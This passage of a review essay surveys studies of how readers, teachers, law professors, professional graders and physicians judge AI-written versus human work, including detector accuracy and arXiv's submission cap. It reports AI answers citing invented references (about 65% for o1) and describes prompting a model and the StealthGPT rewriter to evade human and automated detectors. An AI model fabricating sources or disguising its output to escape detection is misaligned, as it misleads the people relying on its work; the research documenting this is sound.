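Press reports differ on the number of participants. The Star gives nearly 2,000. The preprint lists 1,498 people in the first experiment and 905 in the other two combined. For the published version, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East gives 1,682 in the first experiment. Dan Holloway, news editor of the Alliance of Independent Authors, gives more than 1,600, plus 900 in the other two, so the total is about 2,600. The first experiment used only six stories, and the AI's lead might be different with another six.

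In the other two experiments, participants read a human story and a ChatGPT story on the same theme and tried to pick out the human one. They were right about 40% of the time in one experiment and 52% in the other. The Star mentions only the lower figure. If about half of the 905 people took part in that experiment, guessing would nearly always have produced an accuracy between 45% and 55%. The 40% result suggests that readers relied on the same misleading cue, as the poetry readers did, at least for those stories.

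People who described themselves as experienced with AI did better at this task, but those who described themselves as experienced with fiction did not. This does not contradict the results with Chakrabarty's writers, who had trained to write fiction, but it suggests that recognizing AI prose depends on having seen a lot of it. Even professional writers can lack that experience. In an informal test of short fantasy stories that the novelist Mark Lawrence (2025) ran online, one of the contributing authors made five guesses, got four wrong, and named two AI stories as the best.

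### Why labelled ratings are a poor check on quality

The effect of labels also appears in larger studies. Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans ran 16 experiments with 27,491 participants, according to PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*. Participants rated a text 6.2% lower on average when told that AI had written it, according to the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*. The researchers found nothing that reliably reduced this penalty. Participants were just as harsh when told that a person had used AI as a tool. Some of the stories were award-winning work by human authors.

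Wouter Haverals and Meredith Martin swapped the labels on human and AI texts to separate the effect of the label from that of the text. They used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* (1947), which retells one trivial incident in 99 different styles, and had GPT-4 write its own versions. In the task, described in Princeton CDH's *Everyone prefers human writers even AI* (2025), 556 people saw two texts and chose the one that better captured a particular style. Some saw no labels, some saw correct labels, and some saw Queneau's text labelled as AI and GPT-4's as human. All the groups saw the same texts, so differences between them had to come from the labels.

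The label shifted people's choices by 13.7 percentage points towards whichever text they believed to be human. People also changed their reasons, treating the same feature as a strength under one label and a weakness under the other. Haverals and Martin also gave the task to 13 AI models, which showed a bias of 34.3 points. Replacing human judges with AI judges would therefore make the problem worse if the judges can see who wrote each text.

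When evaluators see a label, their ratings mix their opinion of the text with their opinion of its source, and the two cannot be separated afterwards. Sears and Weisberg's readers rated the AI stories about 6% higher for quality, and in Raj and colleagues' experiments, disclosing AI authorship lowered a text's ratings by about 6%. The studies used different materials, so the match is a coincidence, but a comparison with accurate labels could easily have ended in a tie that hid both effects.

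A reader who cannot check a text can reasonably distrust it because of its source. If an AI often invents citations, a reader who cannot look them up should be more wary of its reports. But that judgment is based on the AI's record and adds nothing to what the reader knows about the sentences on the page. A short story makes few claims that need checking, so a label saying who or what wrote it is mostly a source of bias.

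Removing the labels does not help if evaluators can work out the source. Chakrabarty's trained readers may have recognized many of the prompted excerpts as AI and marked them down for it. A penalty the size of the one Haverals and Martin measured would not fully explain the trained readers' preference for human writing. They chose the prompted AI excerpt 30 percentage points less often than general readers did, which is more than twice the effect of the label. But writers may well be more hostile to AI than the average person, so their penalty could be larger. Fine-tuning removed most of the signs of AI authorship, so the 58% of choices that then went to the AI probably better reflects what the trained readers thought of the prose.

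## Essays, application statements and manuscripts judged by teachers and reviewers

Detecting AI authorship matters in its own right for essays, application statements and manuscripts because their readers, unlike readers of short stories, use them to judge the writer. A teacher's mark should measure what the student can do. Admissions committees read personal statements as evidence of an applicant's motives and ability, and reviewers often take a well-written manuscript as a hint that its authors work carefully. If an AI wrote the text, most of that evidence is lost, however good the text is.

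### How often teachers and reviewers are right

Most teachers and reviewers are not much better than chance at telling AI writing from human writing. The table's results for paediatricians come from *Re-evaluating the role of personal statements in pediatric residency admissions* (Curry, Kirpalani and colleagues, 2025), and the other results come from studies that Ramos reviewed.

| Evaluators | Texts | Accuracy |
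|---|---|---|
| 60 trainee teachers | School essays in the style of 17-year-olds | 49.9% |
| 63 German university lecturers | Excerpts resembling student theses | 57% on AI texts, 64% on human texts |
| 17 medical school admissions readers | Personal statements | 56% |
| 4 paediatricians who select trainees | Personal statements | 59% |
| 20 oral and maxillofacial surgeons | Whole manuscripts of about 2,500 words | 54% |
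| 2 raters for a physical therapy programme | Personal statements | 97% and 99% |

The lecturers did a little better than chance, but not nearly well enough to act on their suspicions. They mistook 36% of the human texts for AI writing. If an AI wrote 200 out of 1,000 theses, lecturers with this accuracy would flag 114 of them and also 288 of the 800 human-written ones, so about seven in ten of their accusations would be false.

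Vaccaro, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Death of the Personal Statement*, took essays that applicants had submitted in 2019, before ChatGPT existed, and had it write new essays from summaries of them. Like the poetry readers, the admissions readers were more likely to think a person had written an essay if they scored it highly. But the AI essays scored higher on average, so this inference tended to mislead them.

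### Two raters who were almost never wrong

In *Human or Machine?*, Goodman, Lee and colleagues (2025) mixed 50 statements by 2021–22 applicants to a Mayo Clinic physical therapy programme with 50 by Google's Gemini. The two raters each misclassified at most three of the 100 statements and agreed almost completely (kappa 0.92).

Goodman's raters may have had an easier task. They read 50 statements by a single AI model, enough for its patterns to become obvious, while Vaccaro's readers completed an average of about 19 scoring forms each and Curry's paediatricians 30. The AI may also have been given less material. In the other two studies, it received the content of a real applicant's statement, so its essays could include that person's experiences. Goodman and colleagues describe their statements only as Gemini-generated, and a model given no personal details tends to write in generalities.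 The texts also differed measurably in wording. Given one random human statement and one random AI statement, a statistic on repeated wording would correctly identify which was which 86% of the time.

Or the raters may have known what AI writing looks like. The study compared them only with software, so it cannot show which explanation is right, but other research best supports the last one.

### Readers who write with AI

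Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, paid freelancers to read non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words. Half came from publications such as *The New York Times* and *National Geographic*. An AI wrote the other half, matching each article to a published one in title, subtitle and approximate length.

Four of the first five readers rarely used AI or never used it for writing. They caught 57% of the AI articles but also flagged about 52% of the human ones, which is close to guessing, and their average confidence was 4 out of 5. The fifth edited AI text every day and was almost always right. The researchers then found four more people with a similar background, who all did about as well. Together, the fifth reader and these four caught 93% of the AI articles in the first round and wrongly flagged only about 4%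 of the human ones.

The five went on to judge 300 articles in five rounds. A majority vote among them got one article wrong.

The inexperienced readers had mistaken ideas about AI writing. They treated any fancy word as a sign of AI, while the experienced readers knew which words the models overused. They also thought people were more likely than AI to write grammatical sentences, when the opposite was true.

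Voting worked well for the experienced readers because they relied on different clues. One noticed the names Emily and Sarah, at least one of which appeared in 63% of the GPT-4o articles. Another checked whether the quotations sounded like real speech. Because they made different mistakes, they could outvote a reader who was wrong, unlike the poetry readers, who all relied on the same wrong cue.

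### Whether the skill can be learned, and how long it lasts

The five readers received no training or feedback during the study, so they must have picked up the skill beforehand. Encouragingly, the researchers correctly predicted from people's working habits who would have it, four times out of four. But people who edit and write copy for a living may be unusually attentive readers anyway. A proper test would assign people at random to training or to regular use of AI. Russell and colleagues expect training to help but did not test it.

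Individual readers could become much less accurate when the model changed. One reader caught 93% of paraphrased GPT-4o articles but only 17% of those by o1-Pro, a newer model the readers had not seen before. This reader took contractions and slang as signs of a human author, and o1-Pro used both often. Another had learned which words ChatGPT tends to overuse but not which ones Claude does, and wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles as AI-written in the Claude round.

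In the last round, the researchers tried to fool the readers by compiling the readers' own clues into a guidebook and instructing o1-Pro to avoid everything in it. The reader whom o1-Pro had already fooled caught none of these articles, but the majority vote was still right every time. The other readers evidently noticed more than they had written down, such as the AI's repeated use of titles like "Dr." and "Prof." GPT-4o caught only 3% of the articles when it was given the same guidebook and asked to detect them.

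The majority was still right because only one member of the group failed completely. If two more had fallen for the same trick, the majority would have been wrong. The models in the study have also long been superseded, and readers who could recognize their writing in early 2025 may not recognize that of current models. Detection is probably a learnable skill, but it needs constant updating, and a reader who has fallen behind may not notice, since the inexperienced readers in the study were nearly as confident as the experienced ones.

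### Automatic detectors

Russell and colleagues paid $2 per article, so a panel of five cost $10. The detection program Pangram matched the panel's accuracy and costs about two cents per text, according to Jabarian and Imas (2025). Their paper, *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, compared three commercial detectors and a free one on 1,992 human texts, ranging from restaurant reviews to novels, and on versions of each text written by four AI models. All the human texts dated from before 2020, which rules out hidden AI use.

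A detector gives each text a score, usually between 0 and 1, and flags the text as AI if the score reaches a certain threshold. It can go wrong by flagging human writing (a false positive) or by missing AI writing (a false negative). With the threshold at 0.5, the results were:

| Detector | Human texts flagged | AI texts missed, depending on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 1.3% to 2.7% |
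| OriginalityAI | 0.1% | 2.7% to 37% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3% to 2.9% |
| RoBERTa (free) | 95% | 0.5% to 1.8% |

RoBERTa misses very little AI text because it flags nearly everything, so a low miss rate is meaningless without the rate at which human writing is wrongly flagged. Raising the threshold for flagging text protects honest writers but lets more AI text through.

The right balance depends on the institution. A university might prefer to miss many AI essays rather than accuse one honest student, while a website fighting fake reviews might prefer the reverse. But an institution cannot apply the same threshold, such as 0.7, to every detector, because each has its own scale. Jabarian and Imas propose a *policy cap* instead. The institution first decides what share of human texts it is willing to flag wrongly, such as 0.5%. It then adjusts each detector's threshold to stay within that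 limit and compares how much AI text each one misses. Under a cap of 0.5%, only Pangram kept its ability to catch AI text. The other commercial detectors did much better under a cap of 1%.

The study's strictest cap on false positives was one human text in 10,000, which is more than its data can support. Finding no false positives in 1,992 texts is compatible with a true rate of about 0.15%. At that rate, a university that checked 20,000 honest essays could accuse about 30 innocent students. The study also appears to have set its thresholds on the same texts it used for the comparison, which makes detectors look a little better than they would on new texts.

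These results do not apply to detectors in general. ZeroGPT correctly classified 91% of the medical school essays, but Vaccaro and colleagues still considered its false positives too frequent for admissions. Jabarian and Imas also ran the AI texts through StealthGPT, a program that rewrites text to avoid detection. GPTZero then missed about half or more of them in most categories. Pangram held up well against StealthGPT, but it missed nearly all of the fine-tuned fiction in the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues. Jabarian and Imas expect an arms race and recommend regular public audits.

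Their benchmark also omits texts that combine human and AI work, which are probably the hardest case for a teacher. A student may write a draft and have an AI correct the grammar, or supply the ideas and have it write the sentences. Jabarian and Imas point out that institutions may want to treat these uses differently, but a teacher cannot tell from a single score which one took place.

### What authorship leaves open

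A teacher needs to know whether an AI wrote a school essay because an AI-written essay is poor evidence of what the student knows, even if every sentence in it is true. A reviewer of a scientific manuscript mainly needs to know whether the methods support the conclusion, and cannot determine that from who wrote it.

An AI-written manuscript might report fewer infections after a new surgical technique. If someone changed "fewer" to "more" throughout, at least one version would misreport the data, but a detector that works from wording would give both nearly the same score. A reader who recognizes AI phrasing would do no better. Russell and colleagues did not examine factual accuracy because their readers hardly seemed to use it as a clue.

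The surgeons' 54% is therefore less alarming than it sounds if they can find the flaws in a manuscript's methods. If they cannot, then even if they knew who wrote it, they would have a reason to be suspicious but would still not know what to correct.

### Polish without effort

A clear and fluent essay used to be at least weak evidence of ability or hard work, because writing one took a weak writer far more effort than a strong one. AI has nearly removed that difference in effort, so readers can now infer much less from clear, fluent writing.

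Reviewers still respond to polish. Ramos notes that evaluators often rated the AI documents higher in three of the reviewed studies, which covered medical school essays, applications for spine surgery training and the surgical manuscripts. The medical school essays show this most clearly because each AI version drew on a real applicant's essay. The AI versions averaged 5.02 on a seven-point scale and the originals 4.67, a difference of only about a quarter of a standard deviation. The applicants' experiences were supposedly the same in both versions, so most of the gain probably came from presentation.

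Some studies found no such advantage. *Distinguishing Between AI-Generated and Human-Written Electronic Residency Application Service (ERAS) Personal Statements*, a small pilot study in otolaryngology, found no significant difference between AI and human statements in readability, originality or persuasiveness. It also describes a study in which 30 members of an emergency medicine directors' council read five AI statements and five real ones, and rated the two groups about equally on writing, personal qualities and likely effect on an interview decision.

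Curry and colleagues found no significant difference overall between the AI and human statements, but two of their paediatricians, who read the same 30 statements, had opposite preferences. One gave the AI statements an average of 7.0 out of 10 and the human ones 5.9, while the other gave the AI statements 4.9 and the human ones 7.1. Agreement between these two on individual statements was below zero, and so was agreement between the other two paediatricians. An applicant's score therefore depended heavily on who read the statement. Curry and colleagues note that personal statements had this problem long before chatbots.

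Ramos thinks it is partly good that readers can no longer judge applicants by how polished their writing is, because wealthier applicants could always pay an editor and readers have always marked down people writing in a second language. Ramos wants committees to value only the verifiable information in a statement about what the applicant has done. This seems right, but checking whether someone really ran a clinic takes longer than noticing that they write well, and committees relied on fluency partly because it was quick.

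### arXiv's limit on submissions

Scientific publishing has the same difficulty on a larger scale. arXiv is a website where researchers share papers before peer review, and volunteer moderators reject submissions that do not meet its standards. Singh (2025) writes that on arXiv "presentation doesn't mean what it used to", because AI can produce text that looks like scholarship.

On October 1, 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers per calendar month, with no more than three active submissions at a time. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. There used to be a practical limit to how fast people could write papers, and moderators only had to restrain the few who far exceeded it. Monthly submissions nearly doubled from 20,569 in September 2024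 to 40,363 in September 2026, or more than 1,300 a day. The September 2026 papers generated almost 9,000 support tickets.

arXiv had already tried to be more selective. In late 2025 it stopped taking review articles and position papers in computer science unless a journal or conference had accepted them after peer review. The journalist Gault (2026) reports that in January it began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an established one, and that in May it announced one-year bans for people who submit careless AI-generated work. According to Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, a fairly small group of authors still takes up a disproportionate share of the moderators' time with poor papers, which can delay good ones by days or weeks.

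A better AI detector would not solve this. arXiv allows authors to use AI if they disclose it and the research meets its standards, so a moderator who knows that an AI wrote a paper still has to decide whether the paper is good. That takes expert readers, and arXiv has too few. A limit on the number of submissions requires no such judgment, but it restricts productive researchers as much as careless ones.

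Avasthi (2026) objects that the limit ties the pace of science to the time volunteers have for reading, and that even rejected papers count towards the limit. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around the limit by having co-authors take turns submitting, since it applies only to the person who submits a paper.

Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that arXiv received a record 42,152 papers in October, the first month under the limit. That is 4.4% more than in September, compared with the growth of about 3% a month that doubling in two years implies, so there is no sign yet of a slowdown. One month is too little to judge by, and total submissions may be the wrong measure. If the limit mainly stops the small group that Dietterich describes, moderators could have less to do even as submissions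 rise. The number of support tickets, or the time that good papers spend waiting, would be a better test.

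## Professional work judged by fellow professionals

arXiv's moderators need experts to judge whether a paper is good, whoever wrote it. Experts ought to be better at this than lay readers because they know the subject. Two large blind comparisons, one in contract law and one across 44 occupations, asked professionals to choose between AI work and the work of their peers. AI now wins most of the comparisons in both.

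### Sixteen contracts professors

For *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026) recruited 16 professors from 14 American law schools who taught first-year contracts from the same casebook (a textbook built around court decisions). Each professor submitted eight questions of the kind students ask after class, and the researchers kept 40. Ten were about what a case or statute says, ten required explaining a legal doctrine, ten required applying the law to an invented situation, and ten were about the policy behind a rule. In one of the invented situations, someone promises $10,000 to the winner of a swimming race, then shouts "I REVOKE!" through a bullhorn when the swimmers are halfway.

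Each professor then answered ten of their colleagues' questions, spending at most three minutes on each and avoiding research where possible. The AI answers came from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, a Google tool that largely runs on the same model but could consult the casebook. Newer models have since overtaken both. The researchers told the two systems to answer as a contracts professor would in office hours, in about 90 words.

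Finally, the professors judged 2,918 pairs of anonymous answers, either a colleague's and an AI's or two AI answers. They never judged their own answers and could not declare a tie. For each pair, they chose the response they would "rather give to a student who asks the question" in office hours or after class. They had to consider clarity, doctrinal accuracy and usefulness for teaching, but decide by their overall judgment.

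The sixteen professors chose the AI answer over a colleague's 75.33% of the time. Each of them preferred the AI more often than not, with the lowest rate at 56%. Individual professors' answers won between 3% and 51% of their comparisons with the AI, so only the best professor matched it. The AI won between 72% and 78% of comparisons for every type of question.

This result goes further than the studies of literary prose, where trained writers preferred human work until the researchers fine-tuned the AI on an author's books. The law professors preferred answers from an ordinary model given a prompt of a few sentences. The professors who wrote the strongest answers were no more likely than the others to choose the human answer, although a study with sixteen judges could easily miss a modest difference.

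### How far the professors agreed

Many legal questions have no single right answer. Salinas and colleagues argue that if professors agree with one another, they must be applying a shared professional standard, and that AI answers can be measured against that standard instead. In Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study*, co-author Sarath Sanga calls this the "latent professional standard that lawyers use to evaluate each other's arguments."

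The main evidence is how often two professors chose the same answer from the same pair. For pairs with Gemini, they agreed about 77% of the time on policy questions, 68% on cases and statutes, and 65% on doctrine and invented situations. Salinas and colleagues compare these figures with a minimum, |1 − 2p|, where p is the share of judges who chose the AI answer in a given pair. They take agreement above this minimum as a sign that the professors shared more than a general preference for AI answers.

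That test is too easy, because people tossing coins can pass it. If four of them split two against two, p is 0.5 and the minimum is zero. But two of the six possible pairings of judges still agree, which makes 33%. A fairer comparison is with judges who each choose Gemini 76% of the time, as the professors did on average, and are otherwise independent. Two such judges would agree this often:

0.76² + 0.24² ≈ 0.64

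On policy questions, the professors clearly agreed more than they would have by chance, with a kappa of nearly 0.4. On the other three types of question, they agreed hardly more than chance, with a kappa of roughly 0.1 or less. The professors agreed that the AI was usually better, but they agreed much less about which pairs it was better in.

Professors were more likely to choose a colleague's answer over the AI's when the other judges also thought highly of that colleague's answers. This is better evidence that they shared some common idea of a good answer, even if any one choice was noisy.

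Such noise is normal in law. The lawyers in JudgmentBench, for example, often misjudged which of two AI answers was meant to be better. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of how people and machines grade legal answers, describes a German mock exam in which 15 or 16 graders marked each script. The highest and lowest marks for a script were on average 6.47 points apart on an 18-point scale. Averaging over many graders removes much of this noise, but Nagl points out that consistent grades are not necessarily valid. Law graders also give higher marks to answers that are longer, use more legal jargon or are more legibly handwritten.

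### Better answers or fuller answers

The AI answers may have been better. But the professors may also have been in a hurry and rewarded whichever answer seemed more complete and clear. The study has some evidence on both possibilities.

Salinas and colleagues tried to separate style from content by measuring seven features that software can count without interpreting the text: length, readability, organization, nuance, references to legal authority, confident tone, and teaching devices such as questions. Length was the strongest predictor of which answer won. With the other features equal, an answer one standard deviation longer than the other (on a logarithmic scale) had about a 65% chance of winning instead of 50% (about 1.9 times the odds).

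The researchers had tried to keep length from mattering by giving the AI a target range, but they based it on the answers professors had written to their own questions in the first round, not on the answers that later competed with the AI's.

Answers that scored as more readable, with shorter words and sentences, lost more often, so the professors did not share the poetry readers' preference for easy text. A readability formula does not measure how clearly an argument is set out, but this result is evidence against the idea that the professors chose answers for their simple prose.

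The AI answers also won more often than the seven features together predicted, which is the paper's best evidence that content mattered. It is not conclusive, because the features cover only part of style. For example, a clumsy sentence in a hastily typed answer might put a reader off without changing any of the seven scores much.

The preference for longer answers is hard to interpret, because an extra sentence may contain an exception that a student needs to know about, or it may be padding that looks thorough. An expert with time to think can tell these apart. The researchers hoped that the professors would judge 150 pairs in about two hours, because judgments had averaged about 45 seconds in their test of the task, roughly the time it takes to read two 90-word answers once. The professors saw all the pairs for one question in a row, so many of the answers would have become familiar, but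 at this pace they would have had little time to look anything up.

Comparing the two AI systems might have shown whether accuracy mattered to the professors. NotebookLM could consult the casebook, so it should have had an advantage on questions the casebook answers. But it won only 42% of its contests with Gemini on those questions, about the same as its 40% overall. Either the professors gave little weight to the extra accuracy, or Gemini already knew first-year contract law so well that consulting the casebook added none.

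The researchers had also asked the professors to be concise and not to spend much time thinking about each answer. An answer written in three minutes is likely to leave something out, so a fuller AI answer could be better for the student. In that case, both explanations would be true, and the study would show that AI can write better answers than hurried professors, but not that it knows more contract law.

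The professors who wrote the 40 questions had labelled 24 of them, including the one about the swimming race, as having a clear answer. Independent experts with as much time as they needed could have marked the answers to these as right or wrong, and compared the marks with the professors' preferences. Salinas and colleagues chose to measure only preference because they were interested in judgment more than recall, so nobody knows how often the preferred answer was also the more accurate one.

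### Errors that nobody flagged

The professors could also flag any answer they considered poor enough to hinder a student's learning. They flagged 3.53% of AI answers and 12.06% of their colleagues' answers, on average across judges and answers. The rates for individual professors' answers ranged from 1% to nearly 40%. Without the professor with the highest rate, the average would still be about 10%, so one bad set of answers does not explain the gap.

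These rates leave out any error too subtle for the judges to notice, so the AI's lower rate does not prove that it made fewer serious mistakes. Suppose that 15 of every 100 answers from each source contained a harmful error. If the professors noticed 80% of the errors in their colleagues' answers and 24% of those in the AI's, they would flag 12% of the human answers and 3.6% of the AI answers, almost exactly as they did.

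The study provides no evidence that AI errors were that much harder to notice, but it cannot rule this out because nobody checked the answers separately. Some worry is justified, since a mistake in a full and orderly answer may attract less attention than the same mistake in a hasty one.

Flags can also overstate the number of errors. The button was labeled "Low Quality: Harms student learning", so a professor might have clicked it for an answer that was correct but too short to help. Professors writing in three minutes probably produced more such answers than the AI did. The gap between 3.53% for the AI and 12.06% for the professors is good evidence that the AI answers looked safer to experts, but the true error rates could be closer together or further apart.

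### GDPval

OpenAI's researchers gave their judges much more time. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes a test built from the ordinary work of 44 occupations, including accounting, nursing and software development. The researchers started with the nine sectors that each make up more than 5% of the American economy. From each sector, they chose the occupations with the highest total wages among those in which at least 60% of the work is digital. They used GPT-4o to classify tasks as digital or not.

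Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on real work from their jobs. Each consisted of a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a spreadsheet, a legal document or a slide deck. At least three reviewers checked each task. A task would take a professional about seven hours on average.

For 220 of these tasks, other professionals from the same occupation compared the AI's product with the human one, with neither labeled. Comparisons took over an hour on average. Each model attempted every task three times, and three graders judged each attempt.

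The blinding was imperfect. The researchers removed model names from the files but did not edit the contents, and some models had recognizable habits. OpenAI's models used many em dashes, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

Graders could call a tie, which counted as half a win. With ties scored this way, two graders of the same work agreed 71% of the time on average. Agreement was higher for weaker models, whose work was easier to tell from a professional's and lost more predictably. Agreement will therefore probably fall as models approach the human level, when the graders' choices are most informative. Patwardhan and colleagues do not report kappa, which they consider less suitable for results that include ties.

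The best model in the 2025 paper, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied in 47.6% of comparisons. By April 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*, the figure was 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Because ties count as much as wins, a model that tied on every task would score 100%.

OpenAI seems to have stopped using the test since then. In October 2026, EconoTimes noted that OpenAI had given no GDPval result for its newer model, GPT-6 Astra. Other researchers still use the tasks, sometimes with an AI model in place of the expert graders. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) did this, and its AI judge agreed with human experts on 23 of 32 comparisons.

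### When human work stops being the standard

As long as professionals usually do better than the AI, their work helps a grader see what is wrong with the AI's. If the accountant included a tax liability and the AI did not, the omission is obvious when the two spreadsheets are side by side. Once the AI wins most comparisons, this help becomes less reliable. If both the accountant and the AI missed the liability, comparing their spreadsheets won't reveal the error, and the AI can win with a spreadsheet that is wrong.

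The score also becomes less informative. A model that is slightly better than a professional on every task would win nearly every time, and so would one that is far better. How often either wins also depends on how consistent the graders are. Suppose that one work in each pair really is better and that graders make independent mistakes. Agreement of 71% between graders would then mean that each picks the better work about 82% of the time, because 0.82² + 0.18² ≈ 0.71. A model that did better work than the professional on every task would score only about 82%.

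This rough estimate ignores ties and uses agreement figures from older models, but it suggests that a score around 85% could already be close to the highest that graders like these can give. Some of the remaining losses may be grading mistakes. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts review comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, and those experts judged GPT-5's work to be better in about 23% of their ratings.

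Patwardhan and colleagues say that their measure has no upper limit, because a stronger AI model can replace the human professional as the opponent. This keeps scores from bunching near 100%. But graders would then have to choose between two pieces of work that may both be better than their own, and find faults that their profession's usual work would not reveal.

A win rate also doesn't show how bad the losing work was. In about 29% of the second ratings, experts called GPT-5's losing work bad or catastrophic, including about 3% where they called it catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. Most of the other losing work was usable but weaker than the professional's. An employer would care much more about the catastrophic failures than about whether the model won 80% or 85% of comparisons.

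In a later version of the paper, Patwardhan and colleagues sorted the graders' written reasons and found that graders had mentioned factual errors in only 2.2% to 3.4% of the work of four leading models. Missing content and bad formatting together came up more often. With an hour and the source files, these graders should have caught more errors than the law professors, whom the researchers expected to spend less than a minute on each pair. But like the professors' flags, these percentages include only errors that a grader noticed and thought worth mentioning.

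### The cost of checking

Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated how much time a professional would save by letting an AI try a task first, reviewing the result and redoing the work if it was not good enough. The expected time is

T = M + R + (1 − w)H

where M is the time the model takes, R the time for the review, H the time a professional needs to do the task alone, and w the chance that the AI's work is good enough, for which they used its win rate. On average, a professional needed 404 minutes for the work and 109 minutes for the review. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes and won 39% of the time, so the expected total is about 360 minutes, only 11% less than doing the work without AI.

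Suppose a model's work is good enough 85% of the time and nothing else changes. The total time falls to about 174 minutes, of which review takes 109. Because review then takes more time than anything else, an employer who wanted to save more time would be tempted to cut it.

The formula assumes that the reviewer always recognizes unacceptable work. It also leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, as Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge. Both simplifications make relying on a quick review look safer than it may be.

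### Tasks, effort and consequences

Both studies used self-contained tasks. The law questions took a paragraph to answer. The GDPval tasks were much longer, but each came with full instructions and ended with a single product. In most jobs, people also have to work out what a client needs, ask colleagues and change course. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their length on average, GPT-5 did worse because it had trouble inferring the missing context. In the 2025 results, models also won less often on tasks that take professionals longer.

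Scores also depend on the choice of tasks. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue in *GDPx* that selecting occupations by their share of the economy is the wrong way to track the best models. Their own test covers fields such as chip design, cybersecurity and quantitative trading, and the best model scored 12% when they published it in November 2026. A high score on GDPval therefore does not mean that AI can do most expert work.

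A product that took a professional seven hours, as in GDPval, is much harder to match than a professor's three-minute answer, as in the law study. GDPval is therefore better evidence that AI can match careful human work, while the law study compares AI with what a student might hear from a busy teacher. The law study's sixteen professors also volunteered from a pool of 60, and a disproportionate number of them came from the most highly ranked law schools.

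Neither study tracked what happened when someone used the work. A student might have learned more from the answer that lost, and a client might have discovered a mistake in a contract months later. Salinas and colleagues state that their results do not prove any benefit to students. Physicians have made similar comparisons in medicine, where the missing outcome is the patient's health.

Evaluators can measure outcomes if they are willing to wait. *StudentBench* (2026) reports that AI and human tutoring led to equal gains on the GRE, an entrance exam for graduate school. The study also offers modest evidence that expert preferences reflect real differences in quality. AI tutors whose practice problems experts preferred tended to have fewer students dispute their answers, with a correlation of 0.71 for mathematical problems. However, students may dispute correct answers or fail to dispute wrong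 ones.

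## Medical answers judged by physicians and by the public

In an early study, Ayers and colleagues (2023) compared ChatGPT's replies to patients' questions with replies physicians had posted on a public forum. The clinicians who judged them preferred ChatGPT's replies and found them more empathetic. In later studies, the judges have included physicians in other countries, physicians who knew which answers came from an AI, and people with no medical training. Whether the preferred answers are correct matters more in medicine than in poetry, because a wrong medical answer can hurt someone.

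### Rankings by 52 physicians

In *Assessment of Physician Preferences for Large Language Model–Generated Responses Across Geographic Regions*, Brooks, Blankson and colleagues (2026) took questions and physicians' replies from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum whose moderators check the credentials of people answering as doctors. They pasted the questions, unedited, into GPT-4.0 and Meta AI. Fifty-two physicians then each read three questions and ranked the three unsigned answers to each one.

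GPT-4.0's answers had an average rank of 1.63, Meta AI's 1.83 and the physicians' 2.53, where 1 is best. GPT-4.0 ranked above the physician in 118 of 150 rankings. The physicians' average rank equals 1 plus the shares of rankings they lost to GPT-4.0 and to Meta AI, so Meta AI must have ranked above the physician in about 74% of them.

The study was too small to compare regions and levels of experience as intended. Of the 52 physicians, 25 worked in North America, 13 in Africa and eight in Asia. Meta AI supposedly led in Europe and the Americas, but each of these regions had a single respondent, and the paper's abstract and results give different figures for them. The physicians' answers still came last among judges at every level of experience. The nine judges who had practised for more than 15 years gave AI answers an average rank of 1.75 and physicians' answers 2.62.

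Brooks and colleagues suggest that the judges may have preferred the AI answers partly because they were more fluent and better organized, while the physicians' replies were often conversational. That difference weakens the blinding, since a neatly formatted answer is easy to recognize as the AI's beside a casual forum post. The judges may also have meant different things by "most preferred", with some going by accuracy and others by clarity, and nobody checked separately whether the answers were right.

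### Giving every answer the same layout

Physicians did not prefer AI answers in a study that removed differences in presentation. Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues (2026), in *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, worked with five physicians at an Israeli hospital. Each physician first took five difficult cases to GPT-4o, o1 and OpenEvidence, an AI tool for clinicians that draws on the medical literature, and rated the answers knowing which system had written them. Each then submitted five new cases and received four unsigned answers per case. Researchers obtained three from the same AI systems, and a trained researcher wrote the fourth after searching the literature by hand. All four had a similar layout, length and style.

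The physicians' median satisfaction with the AI answers was 4 out of 5 in both stages (p = 0.90). This is poor evidence that blinding makes no difference, because the two stages used different cases and the physicians questioned the AI themselves only in the first. Either change could have hidden an effect of knowing the source.

In the blinded stage, the physicians rated the human answers higher for reliability, new information and clarity, but not significantly higher overall. The differences are weak evidence because the researchers tested eight qualities and none of the p-values was below 0.01. Still, there is no sign of the large AI lead that Brooks and colleagues found. Answers based on a careful literature search are harder to beat than forum posts, and the AI answers no longer had better formatting.

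The physicians were also no less satisfied when the references were fake. The AI answers cited 1,344 sources, of which 298 did not exist. About 65% of o1's references were invented, compared with none of OpenEvidence's, yet satisfaction was only weakly and inconsistently related to reference quality. Ben Shitrit and colleagues suspect automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. The physicians may not have looked up the references, since none of the eight satisfaction questions mentioned them. A physician who is satisfied with an answer that has invented references has probably not checked its evidence, though the answer can still give good advice. The study did not assess medical accuracy.

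Many studies in this field do not make clear whether the evaluators were blinded. Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues (2024), in *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare*, reviewed 142 studies in which people evaluated medical AI. Only 41 reported blinding the evaluators, 20 reported not blinding them, and most of the rest did not say.

### Lay readers and inaccurate answers

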